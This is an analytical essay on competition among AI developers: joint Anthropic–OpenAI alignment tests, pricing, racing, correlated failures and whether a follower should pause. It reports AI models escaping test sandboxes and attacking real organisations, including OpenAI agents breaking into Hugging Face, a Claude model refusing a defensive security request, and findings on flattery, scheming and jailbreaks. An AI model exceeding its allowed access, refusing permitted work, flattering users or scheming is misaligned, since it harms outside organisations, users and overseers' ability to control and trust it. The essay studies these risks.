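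*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's comparison of four OpenAI models with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The largest test was an automated audit like those Leike described, covering thousands of long conversations, with Claude as both auditor and judge. OpenAI (2025) tested how well the two Claude models followed conflicting instructions, resisted jailbreaks and avoided false statements, and whether they schemed, or secretly worked against people's wishes.

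| Behaviour tested | Tester | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Helping with harmful requests | Anthropic | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped most readily, while o3 was about as cautious as Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Flattering users or agreeing too easily | Anthropic | Every model except o3 had some trouble |
| Refusing harmless requests | Anthropic | Rare in all models, but most common in o3 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | OpenAI | Claude models did less well than o3 and o4-mini |
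| Avoiding false statements | OpenAI | Claude models refused up to 70% of questions, while o3 and o4-mini refused fewer but made more things up |
| Following conflicting instructions | OpenAI | Claude models did best, slightly ahead of o3 |
| Scheming in staged situations | OpenAI | o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 did best |

Neither company's models were safer in every respect. In one of Anthropic's simulations, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 helped a financial adviser move a 68-year-old widow's savings into risky investments with high fees. But Bowman and colleagues concluded that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were, overall, at least as well aligned as Anthropic's models. Their conclusion is stronger evidence than the same claim from OpenAI would have been, because Anthropic had no commercial reason to praise a competitor.

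The comparisons are rough. Bowman and colleagues ran OpenAI's models in software designed for Claude, which almost certainly explains why GPT-4o and o3 made mistakes with tools in about 6% of conversations. The team also could not use tests that required reading a model's private reasoning. One of OpenAI's tests used prompts that people had written to exploit weaknesses in OpenAI's models, so it might have missed other weaknesses in Claude.

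Both companies reported improvements afterwards. OpenAI said GPT-5, which it had launched earlier in August, was less prone to flattery, false statements and misuse. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.1 was much better than Opus 4 at resisting misuse and somewhat less prone to flattery. The tests may have contributed little to these improvements, since OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's findings mostly matched problems it was already working on. It found more that was new in Anthropic's tests of unusual situations, such as whether a model would report its operator's wrongdoing to outsiders.

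A rival's tests are most useful when they catch faults that the developer's own tests miss. If a developer's tests miss 20% of serious faults, its rival's miss 40%, and the two miss faults independently, only 8% of serious faults go undetected. If the rival's tests catch only faults that the developer's tests also catch, 20% still go undetected.

#### Why it did not become routine

iAfrica reported in 2025 that both companies planned to expand joint testing and hoped that Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta would adopt it too. Nicholas Carlini, one of Anthropic's researchers, wanted it to become a "regular practice". But that same August, Anthropic barred OpenAI from its tools. According to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*, OpenAI's programmers had allegedly broken Anthropic's terms by using Claude while building new GPT models. Bowman and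 colleagues expected joint tests to remain a small part of Anthropic's work because they took so much organising. They thought that publishing tests for anyone to use would reach more developers.

In 2026, before that summer's security incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a second round of testing each other's models, as The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported. According to Wallstreetcn's summary in Chinese, *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a legally binding agreement would have given each company access only to the other's released models, and neither could have kept the other's data.

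Accounts of what happened next conflict. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, wrote that negotiations were continuing in September. Two days later, Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, cited reports that the companies had reached the contract stage and then abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons". Neither account mentions a signed agreement.

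Ehsan suggests some possible reasons why a developer might be reluctant to let a rival test its model. The tester learns where the model fails, and could use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation. The tester could also leave a written record of a danger, which would help people sue if the developer released the model anyway. Musk, who has proposed similar tests, said the liability in such a case "would be enormous". The first two reasons seem weak for this deal, since it covered only models that were already on sale. Fear of lawsuits is more plausible, and it would also make the tests more useful, because a developer that could be sued for ignoring a warning has more reason to fix the fault.

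Rivals have cooperated in other ways. In September 2026, OpenAI's head of global affairs said the company had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). That work could range from exchanging advice to running tests together.

A single developer could get much of the benefit of mutual testing from outside evaluators. OpenAI has given the assessors it invited in November far more access than it gave Anthropic. A company is more willing to show its code and training data to an evaluator that does not sell a competing product. A rival's advantages as a tester are that its staff build similar models and that it gains commercially from finding faults.

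### Price and access

Competition should also lower prices, although each developer has to pay to train its own models. Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, where one firm can supply everyone at a lower total cost than several firms can. Training a model costs a great deal however many people use it, while serving each extra customer costs little.

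In a made-up example, training a model costs $1 billion, serving a customer for a year costs $10, and there are 50 million customers. One firm's average cost is $20 for training plus $10 for service, or $30 per customer. If three firms each train a model and serve a third of the customers, their average cost is $70. A single firm could charge less than half as much as the three, but without competition it might charge $100. Having three firms would then save each customer up to $30 a year, even though the firms spend $2 billion on duplicate training.

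A regulator that limited the single firm to $30 would save customers much more. Vipra and Korinek thought governments might need to regulate the most advanced developers somewhat like public utilities, with rules on prices, quality and equal access. The regulator would have to work out a developer's true costs in a fast-changing industry.

By October 2026, there was still no monopoly on frontier AI models, and some prices were falling steeply. Models divide text into pieces called tokens, and developers usually charge by the token. International Business Times reported that Anthropic had released Claude Haiku 5.5 at 10 or 50 cents per million input tokens and 50 cents or $2.50 per million output tokens, depending on prompt length. Anthropic said the model cost about 75% less to run than Haiku 4.5.

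The fall in prices does not show how much competition contributed to it. Better chips and methods would lower a monopolist's costs too, though it would have less reason to pass the savings on to customers. Researchers could learn more by checking whether developers cut prices soon after a rival releases a model of similar quality.

People also disagree about whether AI is getting cheaper because some look at the cost per token and others at the cost per task. Imagine a chatbot that costs $2 per million tokens and uses 5,000 tokens to attempt a programming problem, so each attempt costs 1 cent. Its successor costs 75% less per token but uses 100,000 tokens because it plans its work and checks it repeatedly, so each attempt costs 5 cents. If the old chatbot solved 10% of problems and the new one solves 90%, the cost per solved problem falls from 10 cents to about 5.6 cents.

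| Measure | Old chatbot | Successor | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $2.00 | $0.50 | 75% lower |
| Cost per attempt | 1 cent | 5 cents | five times higher |
| Cost per solved problem | 10 cents | 5.6 cents | 44% lower |

The last measure is closest to what customers gain, but it leaves out the cost of checking which answers are right. It also doesn't measure harm to third parties. A lower price helps people who want to attack computer systems as well as those who want to defend them.

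#### When one developer's system refuses

Sometimes having several developers to choose from matters more than price. BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) reported that when Hugging Face found OpenAI's agents in its systems in July 2026, it first asked Claude models for help. Claude refused because its safeguards treated studying an attack the same way as carrying one out. Hugging Face then used a model from Z.ai, a Chinese developer.

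If Anthropic had been the only developer, a mistake in its safeguards would have left Hugging Face without such a model. But an attacker whom Claude refuses can also go to another developer, so having several developers makes both mistaken and correct refusals easier to get around.

Anthropic's own judgement was only part of the reason for the refusal. Alex Stamos of Corridor, an AI security company, told BTPM that White House restrictions had made American models harder to use for defence. When a government imposes the same limits on several developers, customers have fewer real alternatives among them.

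### One Western project or several

Some people would give up this variety and merge the West's work on AGI into one project. In *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, Hadshar and Davidson (2024) thought this would probably need substantial US government involvement.

With one project, Western developers would no longer race each other. A government would supervise one organisation instead of several, and spies would have fewer places to steal a model from. Vipra and Korinek noted that a more concentrated industry may also take more account of the risks it creates.

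A single project's effect on China is harder to predict. Hadshar and Davidson thought that it might increase the American lead enough to make racing less intense, or might alarm China into speeding up. Bureaucracy could also slow a single project down, which would be a drawback for people who want the West to stay ahead but an advantage for those who think AI is advancing too fast.

The main argument for having several developers is that a single project would face fewer checks on its power. It would have no rival to reveal its failures, hire its worried employees or offer the public a different system. If the government ran the project, the officials supervising it would also share responsibility for its success. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers an extreme case in which AI progress speeds up so much after the first AGI that the project behind it becomes a world government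 in practice.

Hadshar and Davidson found it very unclear whether a single project would be better than several. They tentatively judged that it would be worse, because it would concentrate power. They thought researchers should work on making either arrangement safer rather than on making a single project more likely. Their work was a rough research note, and they said they were less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

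The number of rivals matters as well as whether there are any. If developers share power equally, adding a second reduces the largest share from 100% to 50%, while adding a sixth reduces it only from 20% to 17%. Someone who fears both concentrated power and racing could therefore prefer two developers to either one or six, but in Polborn's model two is the most dangerous number.

Having several developers now does not guarantee that there will be several later. They can restrain each other only while they have similar capabilities, because a developer that gets far ahead no longer needs to fear its rivals. But "Racing to the Precipice", by Armstrong and others, showed that closely matched developers are also more tempted to cut back on safety. Keeping developers close together both spreads power and makes a dangerous race more likely.

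One compromise would be to have a single project do all the pretraining and ban it from selling anything itself. Private companies would adapt its models and compete for customers. This would end the race in the most expensive stage of development and keep some competition over price. However, the project could favour some companies or refuse to supply others, and every product would inherit the same faults from the original model.

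#### Separate companies, similar policies

Companies that are free to choose different policies may still end up with similar ones. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models, but gradually dropped those bans between 2024 and 2026. They joined xAI and the French developer Mistral in seeking defence work.

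In 2023, at least four American companies ruled out military AI. By 2026, none of the four did. They still differed over narrower limits, as the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon showed. But they had all faced the same large customer, and their separate boards and managers did not preserve any of the original bans.

### Systems with different values

Variety among AIs need not come only from competition. Anthropic calls its written principles for Claude a constitution, and other developers have similar documents. *A Thousand AI Constitutions* argues that each developer should build many different AIs on many constitutions instead of relying on one.

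The paper gives four reasons for variety: it would reduce risk, make AI more politically legitimate, create value that no single system could, and avoid value lock-in, where society gets stuck with the values a few people chose early on.

Whether using several constitutions reduces risk depends on the type of danger. Suppose any constitution has a 5% chance of containing a serious flaw. If every system uses the same one, there is a 5% chance that they are all flawed. If a developer divides its systems equally among 20 constitutions and the flaws are independent, on average 5% of its systems are still flawed. The chance that all of them are flawed falls to almost zero, but the chance that at least one constitution is flawed rises to 64%.

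Variety among AI systems helps when society can cope with some bad systems as long as others work well. If most AI advisers gave honest financial advice, for example, customers could use them to expose a dishonest one. Variety makes things worse when one flawed system could cause a disaster by itself. A developer could reduce this danger by giving all its systems the same strict rules about weapons and human control, and varying only their other values.

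The proposal also weakens one argument for having several companies, since a single developer could offer systems with many different values. But it would not spread power as having several companies does, because the one developer would still choose all the constitutions and could later rewrite them all at once.

### How independent the developers are

In the summer of 2026, it emerged that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests run by the same contractor. The contractor, Irregular, is an Israeli company with about 45 employees that measures how good AI models are at cyberattacks. According to The Indian Express's *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*, the same mistake in Irregular's settings gave the models internet access during tests that were supposed to be isolated.

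Reuters' *How Claude and Open AI models hacked companies* (2026) reported that Anthropic's first case dated from April and that Meta disclosed its case on 5 August without saying when it had happened. OpenAI's case with Irregular became public at about the same time. Irregular said all three companies had suffered "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that Irregular would not say whether the problem had affected other clients.

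The attack on Hugging Face had a different cause. OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment, and no contractor's mistake was involved. Irregular's statement did not cover Google's break-ins because they became public only in September.

The Irregular cases are an example of correlated failure, where several developers' systems or tests fail for the same reason. The three companies compete for customers and differ in how much they say they care about safety, but this did not protect them from an error by a supplier they shared.

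| | Three separate contractors | One shared contractor |
|---|---|---|
| At least one developer has a failure | 27% | 10% |
| All three have a failure | 0.1% | 10% |

Sharing a contractor makes failures less frequent, but each failure affects every developer that uses the contractor. If each developer's failure does its damage separately, the expected number of developers affected is the same whether or not they share. Sharing is worse when society relies on at least one developer's tests being sound. It can also help, because one correction fixes the problem for every client.

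The contractor's mistake let the models reach the internet, but it does not explain why they attacked real organisations there. Models from all three companies did so, which suggests that their training had similar weaknesses. Yet even models from the same company behaved differently. Reuters reported that one Claude model mistook a real company for its fictional target, while another stopped once it recognised that its target was real.

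The companies were also slow to notice. Anthropic did not discover its first case for about three months, and OpenAI did not detect the attack on Hugging Face until after it was over. Having several developers did help bring the problem to light, since a lone developer would have had no rival's disclosure to prompt a search. Anthropic began searching its records because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack, according to BTPM, and announced its findings about a week after OpenAI's disclosure.

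This kind of learning depends on companies admitting their failures. ITPro reported that California's attorney general alleges the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control at OpenAI. Any other developer with similar problems could have learned from those incidents only if OpenAI had disclosed them.

The companies also share investors. Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI and has also made billions of dollars on an investment in Anthropic, as Ehsan noted, and Google's parent company was an early investor in Anthropic. A shared investor has less to gain when one of its companies takes customers from another, so it may put less pressure on them to compete. This could make a race less intense, but it could also keep prices higher.

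The models may share faults as well. In the 2025 tests, five of the six models from OpenAI and Anthropic had some trouble with flattery. A likely reason is that both companies train models on people's ratings, and people often rate agreeable answers highly. Vipra and Korinek warned that if a few models spread throughout the economy, one fault could cause failures in many places at once. Adding another developer reduces this risk only if its models have different faults.

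Outside checks can create the same problem. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a weakness in its methods could leave both companies with the same blind spot. Using different evaluators would make that less likely but would also make the companies' results harder to compare.

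## What a developer behind the leader adds

A developer behind the leader can still offer a substitute when the leader's system refuses a request, or test the leader's models for faults. It is harder to say whether a careful developer can make the worst outcomes less likely without leading, and critics of Anthropic's founding doubt it.

### The case against a careful follower

Suppose the first very powerful AI system decides what happens to everyone. Only the winner's safety then matters directly, so a careful company helps only to the extent that it might win. In the earlier example, a careful entrant as capable as each of the two incumbents raised overall safety from 0.80 to 0.85. If the entrant has only one fifth of each incumbent's performance, it wins one time in 11 and raises overall safety to 0.814. By the rule from that example, the gain disappears if each incumbent's safety falls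 by 1.5 percentage points in response, compared with 7.5 points for an equally capable entrant.

Even an entrant that could never win adds risk if its system is powerful enough to cause a disaster.

#### Customers taken from rivals

A follower can also be economically wasteful. Mankiw and Whinston showed in *Free entry and social inefficiency* (1986) that too many firms tend to enter markets where firms sell the same product, pay a fixed cost to enter and charge more than it costs to serve one extra customer. An entrant counts every customer it wins as a gain, even though it takes many of them from existing suppliers, which Mankiw and Whinston called "business stealing".

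Suppose three developers each spend $1 billion a year on training and have 200 million customers. Each customer pays $40 and costs $20 to serve. When a fourth developer enters, the price falls to $36 and all four end up with 160 million customers. The entrant makes a profit of $1.56 billion, but it has taken 120 million customers from the others and the market has grown by only 40 million. Serving those extra people creates about $18 of value each, or $720 million, which is less than the additional $1 billion of training. Society loses $280 million. (Someone who cared only about users would still welcome the entrant, because existing customers save $4 each at the developers' expense.)

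In this market, three developers would be best, but seven would enter. If eight were best, 26 would enter. Mankiw and Whinston put the resulting waste at only 7.8% of the value the market could provide in the first case and 3.8% in the second.

The result depends on the firms selling the same thing. When customers value variety, an entrant creates benefits it can't fully charge for, and Mankiw and Whinston found that there can then be too few firms instead of too many. Galera, Rodríguez-Tejedo and Molero showed in *Free Entry and Welfare with Different Firms* that entry can also be too low when the product is the same but the firms differ. AI developers differ, and a hospital may benefit much more from a careful one than from another that closely resembles the leader.

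Economists can measure how much of a new firm's business comes from its rivals. *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting* used data from 135 American metropolitan areas to estimate how total listening changes with the number of stations. A similar study of AI would need data on how many of Anthropic's customers came from its rivals, which its revenue figures don't include.

#### A smaller lead

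In the earlier example from Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader 0.3 ahead could choose a safety level of 0.6. If a new company appears 0.1 behind the leader, that safety level falls to 0.2, and the chance of disaster doubles from 40% to 80%.

This assumes that the new company would abandon nearly all of its safety to win. If everyone knew that its safety level would never go below 0.8, the leader could choose a level just under 0.9 and keep the same small lead. So a careful follower puts much less pressure on the leader than a reckless one, provided the leader believes the follower will stay careful. Anthropic made its restraint harder to believe when it dropped its promise to pause.

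Followers may also have more reason to hurry than the leader. In 1983, the economist Jennifer Reinganum showed that an established firm can have a weaker incentive to innovate than a challenger, because its new product partly replaces its old one. If a better model would raise the leader's market share from 60% to 70% but a follower's from 10% to 60%, the follower would gain five times as much. A follower that is too far behind to catch up might give up instead.

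#### Did Anthropic's founding speed up the race?

Some evidence supports Murgia and Zvi, who both think that Anthropic, a safety-focused company, made the race more intense. When Anthropic began to release Claude in 2023, it explained that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed, which suggested that it did not want to be far in front. But that April, TechCrunch reported that the company was telling investors it would build a model ten times as capable as the best then available. A year later, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 and ended OpenAI's lead, the longest on record. That lead may have been the industry's best chance for a leader to slow down without losing its place, though nobody knows whether OpenAI would have used more time that way.

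Defenders often reply that somebody else would have built these models anyway. The journalist Karen Hao disputed a similar claim about OpenAI in her book on the company, concluding that neither Google nor Chinese companies put huge sums into language models until ChatGPT had shown their commercial appeal. One company's choices can therefore speed up a whole field, but here that company was OpenAI, and Anthropic was holding Claude back at the time. Several of Anthropic's founders had helped build ChatGPT's predecessor, GPT-3, as OpenAI employees. That is a reason to criticise them, but it does not show that adding a rival sped up the race.

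### How long anyone leads

The objection that only the leader matters is weaker if the leader keeps changing. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into one Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led that index for about a year from March 2023, and the second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top model changed 17 times between Claude 3 Opus's arrival and the summer of 2026, and the median model led for about seven weeks.

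These figures count models, so they include every time a company beat its own model. In Epoch AI's table, the lead passed from one company to another only twice in the ten months after OpenAI took first place with GPT-5 in August 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the lead on 18 November, and OpenAI regained it 23 days later. OpenAI still had the highest-scoring model on general sale in June 2026.

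Even so, the nearest followers were very close behind. For each model, the table shows how long before its release a rival first matched or beat its score.

| Model | Released | Score | Rival already at that level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 19 February 2026 | 155.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 weeks |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 9 June 2026 | 161.0 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 7 weeks |
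| Muse Spark (Meta) | 8 April 2026 | 154.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 4 months |
| Qwen3.7-Max (Alibaba) | 19 May 2026 | 153.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | 6 months |
| Grok 4.3 Beta (xAI) | 17 April 2026 | 148.9 | GPT-5 | 8 months |

The smallest lags may not be real. Epoch AI's range of plausible scores was 158 to 169 for Claude Fable 5 and 158 to 170 for GPT-5.5 Pro, so either could have been the better model.

By the autumn, Anthropic was ahead on some measures. Artificial Analysis (2026), which publishes a rival index, placed Claude Fable 5.1 first in September and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that the three largest American developers all released flagship models within ten days that month. Anthropic's, Claude Fable 5.2, passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on Artificial Analysis's index (PYMNTS, *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*).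 The model also set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). That score may not be comparable with the ones in the table, because Epoch AI has adopted a new statistical method (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*).

The top-scoring model also doesn't always matter most in practice. In *AI #197*, Zvi called GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model but did most of his work with the older Claude Opus 5.5, because he found the new model less useful in many ways.

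A one in three chance of leading at a decisive moment is therefore more realistic for Anthropic than one in 11. For a company six or eight months behind, even one in 11 may be too high.

### What a follower can do without leading

A follower's customers use its product no matter which developer leads. For everyday harms, business stealing is therefore a benefit, because customers who leave a less careful rival become safer. In the earlier example, suppose the three incumbents' models each seriously injure one user in 100,000 a year and the entrant's injures one in a million. The 120 million customers who switch suffer 1,080 fewer injuries a year, and the 40 million additional users suffer 40. The entrant lowers the total as long as its injury rate is less than three quarters of its rivals' rate.

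None of this helps with a disaster that harms everyone, so for the worst risks a follower's value depends on its influence. A developer can influence its rivals without being in first place. Anthropic published the first safety framework in the middle of GPT-4's long lead, and OpenAI soon published its own. Even a small effect on rivals can matter more than the follower's chance of winning. If the entrant with a one in 11 chance of winning published methods that raised each incumbent's safety by two percentage points, overall safety would be 0.832. More than half of the improvement would come from making its rivals safer.

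A critic can reply that influence does not require training frontier models either. METR helped to develop the idea of safety frameworks without selling any model. Universities and nonprofits can publish safety research, and governments can ask them for advice. But a follower can show that a practice is compatible with staying in business, which these groups can't do. A rival can easily dismiss a nonprofit's proposal as impractical, but it can't so easily dismiss a practice that a competitor a few weeks behind already follows.

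A follower can also study its own models, which are nearly as capable as the leader's. For most safety research, a model that is two months behind is good enough. The exception is a danger that appears first in the leader's model, because a follower might learn of it only after the leader has released that model.

A careful developer behind the leader gives researchers who distrust the leader another place to work, and the leader may improve its practices to keep them. But researchers who leave can no longer object from inside. When Anthropic's founders left, OpenAI lost some of the employees most likely to resist a hasty release.

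#### When a lead protects outsiders

A careful leader can use its head start to help others prepare. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview could find security holes by itself, and let partner organisations use the model to repair their software before the public had access. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious holes in June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos.

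Developers behind the leader limit how long such protection lasts. Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Bogaart and colleagues reported that by November, Epoch AI had used one of these open models, GLM 5.3, to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model worked backwards from fixes that had not yet reached users. That month, OpenAI still allowed only approved customers to use its own security model, which had found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in Firefox.

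Zvi similarly thought that AI's progress in breaking codes could have terrifying consequences if closed American models did not have a large lead. A follower that keeps its weights private and vets its customers does not undermine the leader's precautions in this way, but it can still give the leader a commercial reason to release sooner.

### If the leader pulls away

Most of these replies assume that followers stay close, but this may change as AI systems do more of the research on their successors. One warning sign is METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Another is that public rankings omit models that companies use internally. For example, Linford (2026), in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*, reported that a research system built on an unreleased Anthropic model had proved an 18-year-old conjecture about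 quantum computing by its third day.

Faster AI research can widen the capability gap between the leader and a follower even if the follower stays the same number of months behind. Suppose each developer's rate of progress depends only on the capability of its own best model. A follower that is two months behind then reaches each level of capability two months after the leader, however fast both are going. But if AI research makes progress ten times faster, a two-month lag represents as much progress as 20 months did at the old pace, and the leader's system may be able to do things that the follower's can't.

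In practice, the delay could also change. It would lengthen if being ahead brought the leader customers, chips and researchers that the follower then lacked. The follower might be able to shorten it by copying the leader's published methods or training on answers from the leader's models.

If the gap were large and growing, a follower could no longer expect to take the lead. It would be researching much weaker systems than the leader's, and it would have less to offer recruits. It could still protect its own customers from everyday harms for as long as they kept buying. A law it had helped to pass would still bind the leader, but the leader could drop any practice it had copied from the follower only because it feared losing staff or customers. A follower that expects to be left behind therefore has a reason to use its influence early.

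A developer far ahead of its rivals would at least feel less pressure to cut corners on safety. Whether it would use that freedom to be careful depends on the developer, and those behind it would have little influence over that choice.

### What falling behind does to behaviour

Being behind might also change how carefully a developer acts. The data in Fernández Domingos and Han's *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* support the title's claim less firmly than its wording suggests.

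In each round of the two-player race, a player who chose Safe earned 1 point if the opponent also chose Safe and 0.6 otherwise. A player who chose Unsafe earned 2.4 points against Safe and 2 against Unsafe, and moved half a step further than one who chose Safe. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the race lasted about nine rounds on average. The winner received a prize of 100 points, which tied players shared.

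Because the prize was so large, choosing Unsafe occasionally could earn more points than always choosing Safe or always choosing Unsafe. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90% and an opponent who always chose Safe, a player who also always chose Safe would get 59 points. A player who chose Unsafe just once would win the race by half a step and average about 99 points, even with a 10% chance of losing everything. A player who chose Unsafe every time would average 12.

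The level of risk had some effect, although the 60% and 90% conditions hardly differed. Players who faced a maximum risk of 10% chose Unsafe more often than the others, by about a third of a standard deviation. The researchers added the 10% condition only after seeing early results.

The tendency to copy opponents was stronger, but its size depends on the analysis. In the main analyses, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high after an opponent had chosen it. Some of that increase may reflect differences between pairs in how reckless they are overall, rather than copying. In another analysis that allowed for such differences, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result just missed the usual standard for statistical significance.

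The effect of position was even weaker, and it depended on what happened in the previous round. The table shows the effect on a player of falling one more step behind, based on the fullest version of the analysis.

| Previous round | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe |
|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | 34% higher |
| The player chose Safe, the opponent Unsafe | 8% higher |
| The player chose Unsafe, the opponent Safe | 16% lower |
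| Both chose Unsafe | 19% lower |

Falling behind was associated with noticeably more risk-taking only when both players had just been careful. That result was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was not significant (*p* = 0.113) when the researchers left out each player's first choice. These results were exploratory and could have other explanations. For example, a player who likes risk will choose Unsafe often and so tend to be ahead, which may explain the lower half of the table.

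The rules also gave losers an unusual reason to be reckless. Only a player who won or tied could forfeit their earnings, so someone who was sure to lose could choose Unsafe and collect its higher payment at no risk. A real company in last place would still be held accountable for a disaster its system caused.

The experiment suggests at most that two careful, competing AI companies may find it hard to stay careful once one falls behind. This could be as true of a safety-focused follower as of any other. Anthropic would face more pressure from customers and investors to loosen its commitments if it were six months behind than if it were level.

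### Pausing from behind

There is also an argument that a follower should stop instead. Suppose two developers are racing towards an AI so powerful that whoever builds it first will control the world, unless the AI escapes control and kills everyone. A follower that can't win gains nothing by racing, and its racing makes the leader hurry. If the follower stops and the leader can verify this, the leader can slow down too, and everyone has a better chance of surviving.

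For the follower, this makes sense under four conditions:

- It has no real chance of catching up.
- The leader won't slow down enough by itself to let the follower overtake.
- The follower would rather live in a world run by the leader than risk a catastrophe.
- Coming second has no value that would make it worth continuing.

The leader then has reason to slow down if it can see that the follower has stopped, would notice if the follower started again, and could speed up again in time to stay ahead. It must also believe that no new method will let the follower jump past it in the meantime.

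Stopping can make sense for the follower even if it isn't sure the leader will respond. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 30% if the leader keeps going and 20% if it pauses, and the follower thinks there is a 40% chance that stopping will get the leader to pause. Stopping then raises everyone's chance of survival from 70% to 74%. If the follower could never have won, it loses nothing by stopping.

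Even a small chance of winning can lead the follower to keep racing. Suppose it would win 10% of the time if it continued, and that the danger is the same whoever wins. If it considers the leader's victory half as good as its own, racing is worth 0.7 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5), or 0.385, and stopping is worth 0.74 × 0.5, or 0.37, so it keeps racing. If it considers the leader's victory 80% as good as its own, racing is worth 0.574 and stopping 0.592, so it stops. With these numbers, the follower stops if it considers the leader's victory more than about 64% as good as its own. A follower that distrusts the leader, as Anthropic's founders reportedly distrusted OpenAI's, is therefore less likely to stop.

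The industry in 2026 doesn't meet these conditions. The closest followers can expect to catch up, and second place is worth billions of dollars in sales. If only one follower stops while another stays close behind the leader, that achieves little, so all the close followers would have to stop together. Followers six months or more behind come nearer to meeting the conditions, but they aren't why the leader is hurrying.

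Even in a two-company race, the argument relies on progress being smooth enough for both sides to know who will win, and on a short pause making the AI much safer. If alignment takes years to solve, a six-month pause by the leader may reduce the danger very little. The argument also treats a powerful AI as a prize that the winner will own. If the AI pursues aims of its own, the leader may gain nothing by finishing first, and would then have a reason to stop regardless of what the follower does.

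Trying to create these conditions would also be dangerous. A leader could claim that it must race further ahead so that its rivals give up and everyone can slow down. If the rivals did not give up, the race would just get faster.

The idea may become more useful if one developer pulls well ahead. Anthropic's policy already promises some delay while it has a significant lead. If its closest competitors stopped and let outsiders verify that they had, Anthropic would find it much harder to argue that it could not wait. When Anthropic announced its own delay in November, it was at or near the front and had no such assurance from any developer behind it.

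### What decides a follower's value

If only the winner can cause a disaster, a careful follower's effect depends on four quantities: its chance of leading, how much safer it is than its rivals, how much safety those rivals gain by learning from it, and how much safety they give up under pressure from it. The table combines these quantities for some invented followers, with all figures in percentage points except the chance of leading.

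| Follower | Chance of leading | Safety gap | Rivals' gain from its influence | Rivals' loss from its pressure | Change in overall safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far behind, ignored | 1 in 11 | 15 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.9 |
| Far behind, copied | 1 in 11 | 15 | 2 | 0.5 | +2.7 |
| Close, ignored | 1 in 3 | 15 | 0 | 8 | −0.3 |
| Close, copied | 1 in 3 | 15 | 3 | 8 | +1.7 |
| Close, copied, only slightly safer | 1 in 3 | 5 | 3 | 8 | −1.7 |

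A close follower is more likely to win, but it also affects its rivals more, for better or worse. In this example, the most valuable follower is far behind and widely copied, because it can influence its rivals without pressuring them. This combination may be rare, since rivals have less reason to copy a company that isn't taking their customers or recruits. Amodei thinks influence grows with success. If it grows faster than the pressure on rivals, moving closer to the front is worthwhile.

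If any developer can cause a disaster, the follower's chance of leading no longer matters. As in the earlier example, each rival would need a net gain of at least about two points to offset the danger the follower adds, and none of the followers in the table achieves that.

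## Whether common rules do better than competition alone

A developer can risk slowing down if it trusts its rivals not to take advantage, but few developers have earned that trust. A common rule can replace trust by barring every developer from cutting corners.

In the taxi example, suppose the town bans crossings that take less than 18 minutes, and the lowest possible crash rate at that speed is 1.5 per 100,000 trips. The fast firm's crashes fall from 15 a year to 7.5, and the town's total falls from 20 to 12.5. The slow firm can still offer its safer 20-minute trips, and both firms can compete on fares and better brakes. But neither can win passengers by crossing in 15 minutes, so the slow firm has less reason to speed up.

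A minimum safety standard can lead a developer to exceed it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leading developer could be much safer if it knew its closest rival would never go below a certain level of safety. A law can provide that assurance even when nobody trusts the rival.

The result depends on what the rule covers. Suppose the town only required each taxi firm to publish a speed policy and let an inspector check that drivers followed it. The fast firm could publish a target of 15 minutes, pass every inspection and still have 15 crashes. Inspections would help if its drivers were secretly crossing in 12 minutes, but they would not make speed less profitable. Similarly, audits of AI developers can reveal a safeguard that has failed without the company noticing, but a developer that passes them still gains by finishing first. In Gan's model, that gain is a large part of why applying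 a limit to all three developers works so much better than applying it to one.

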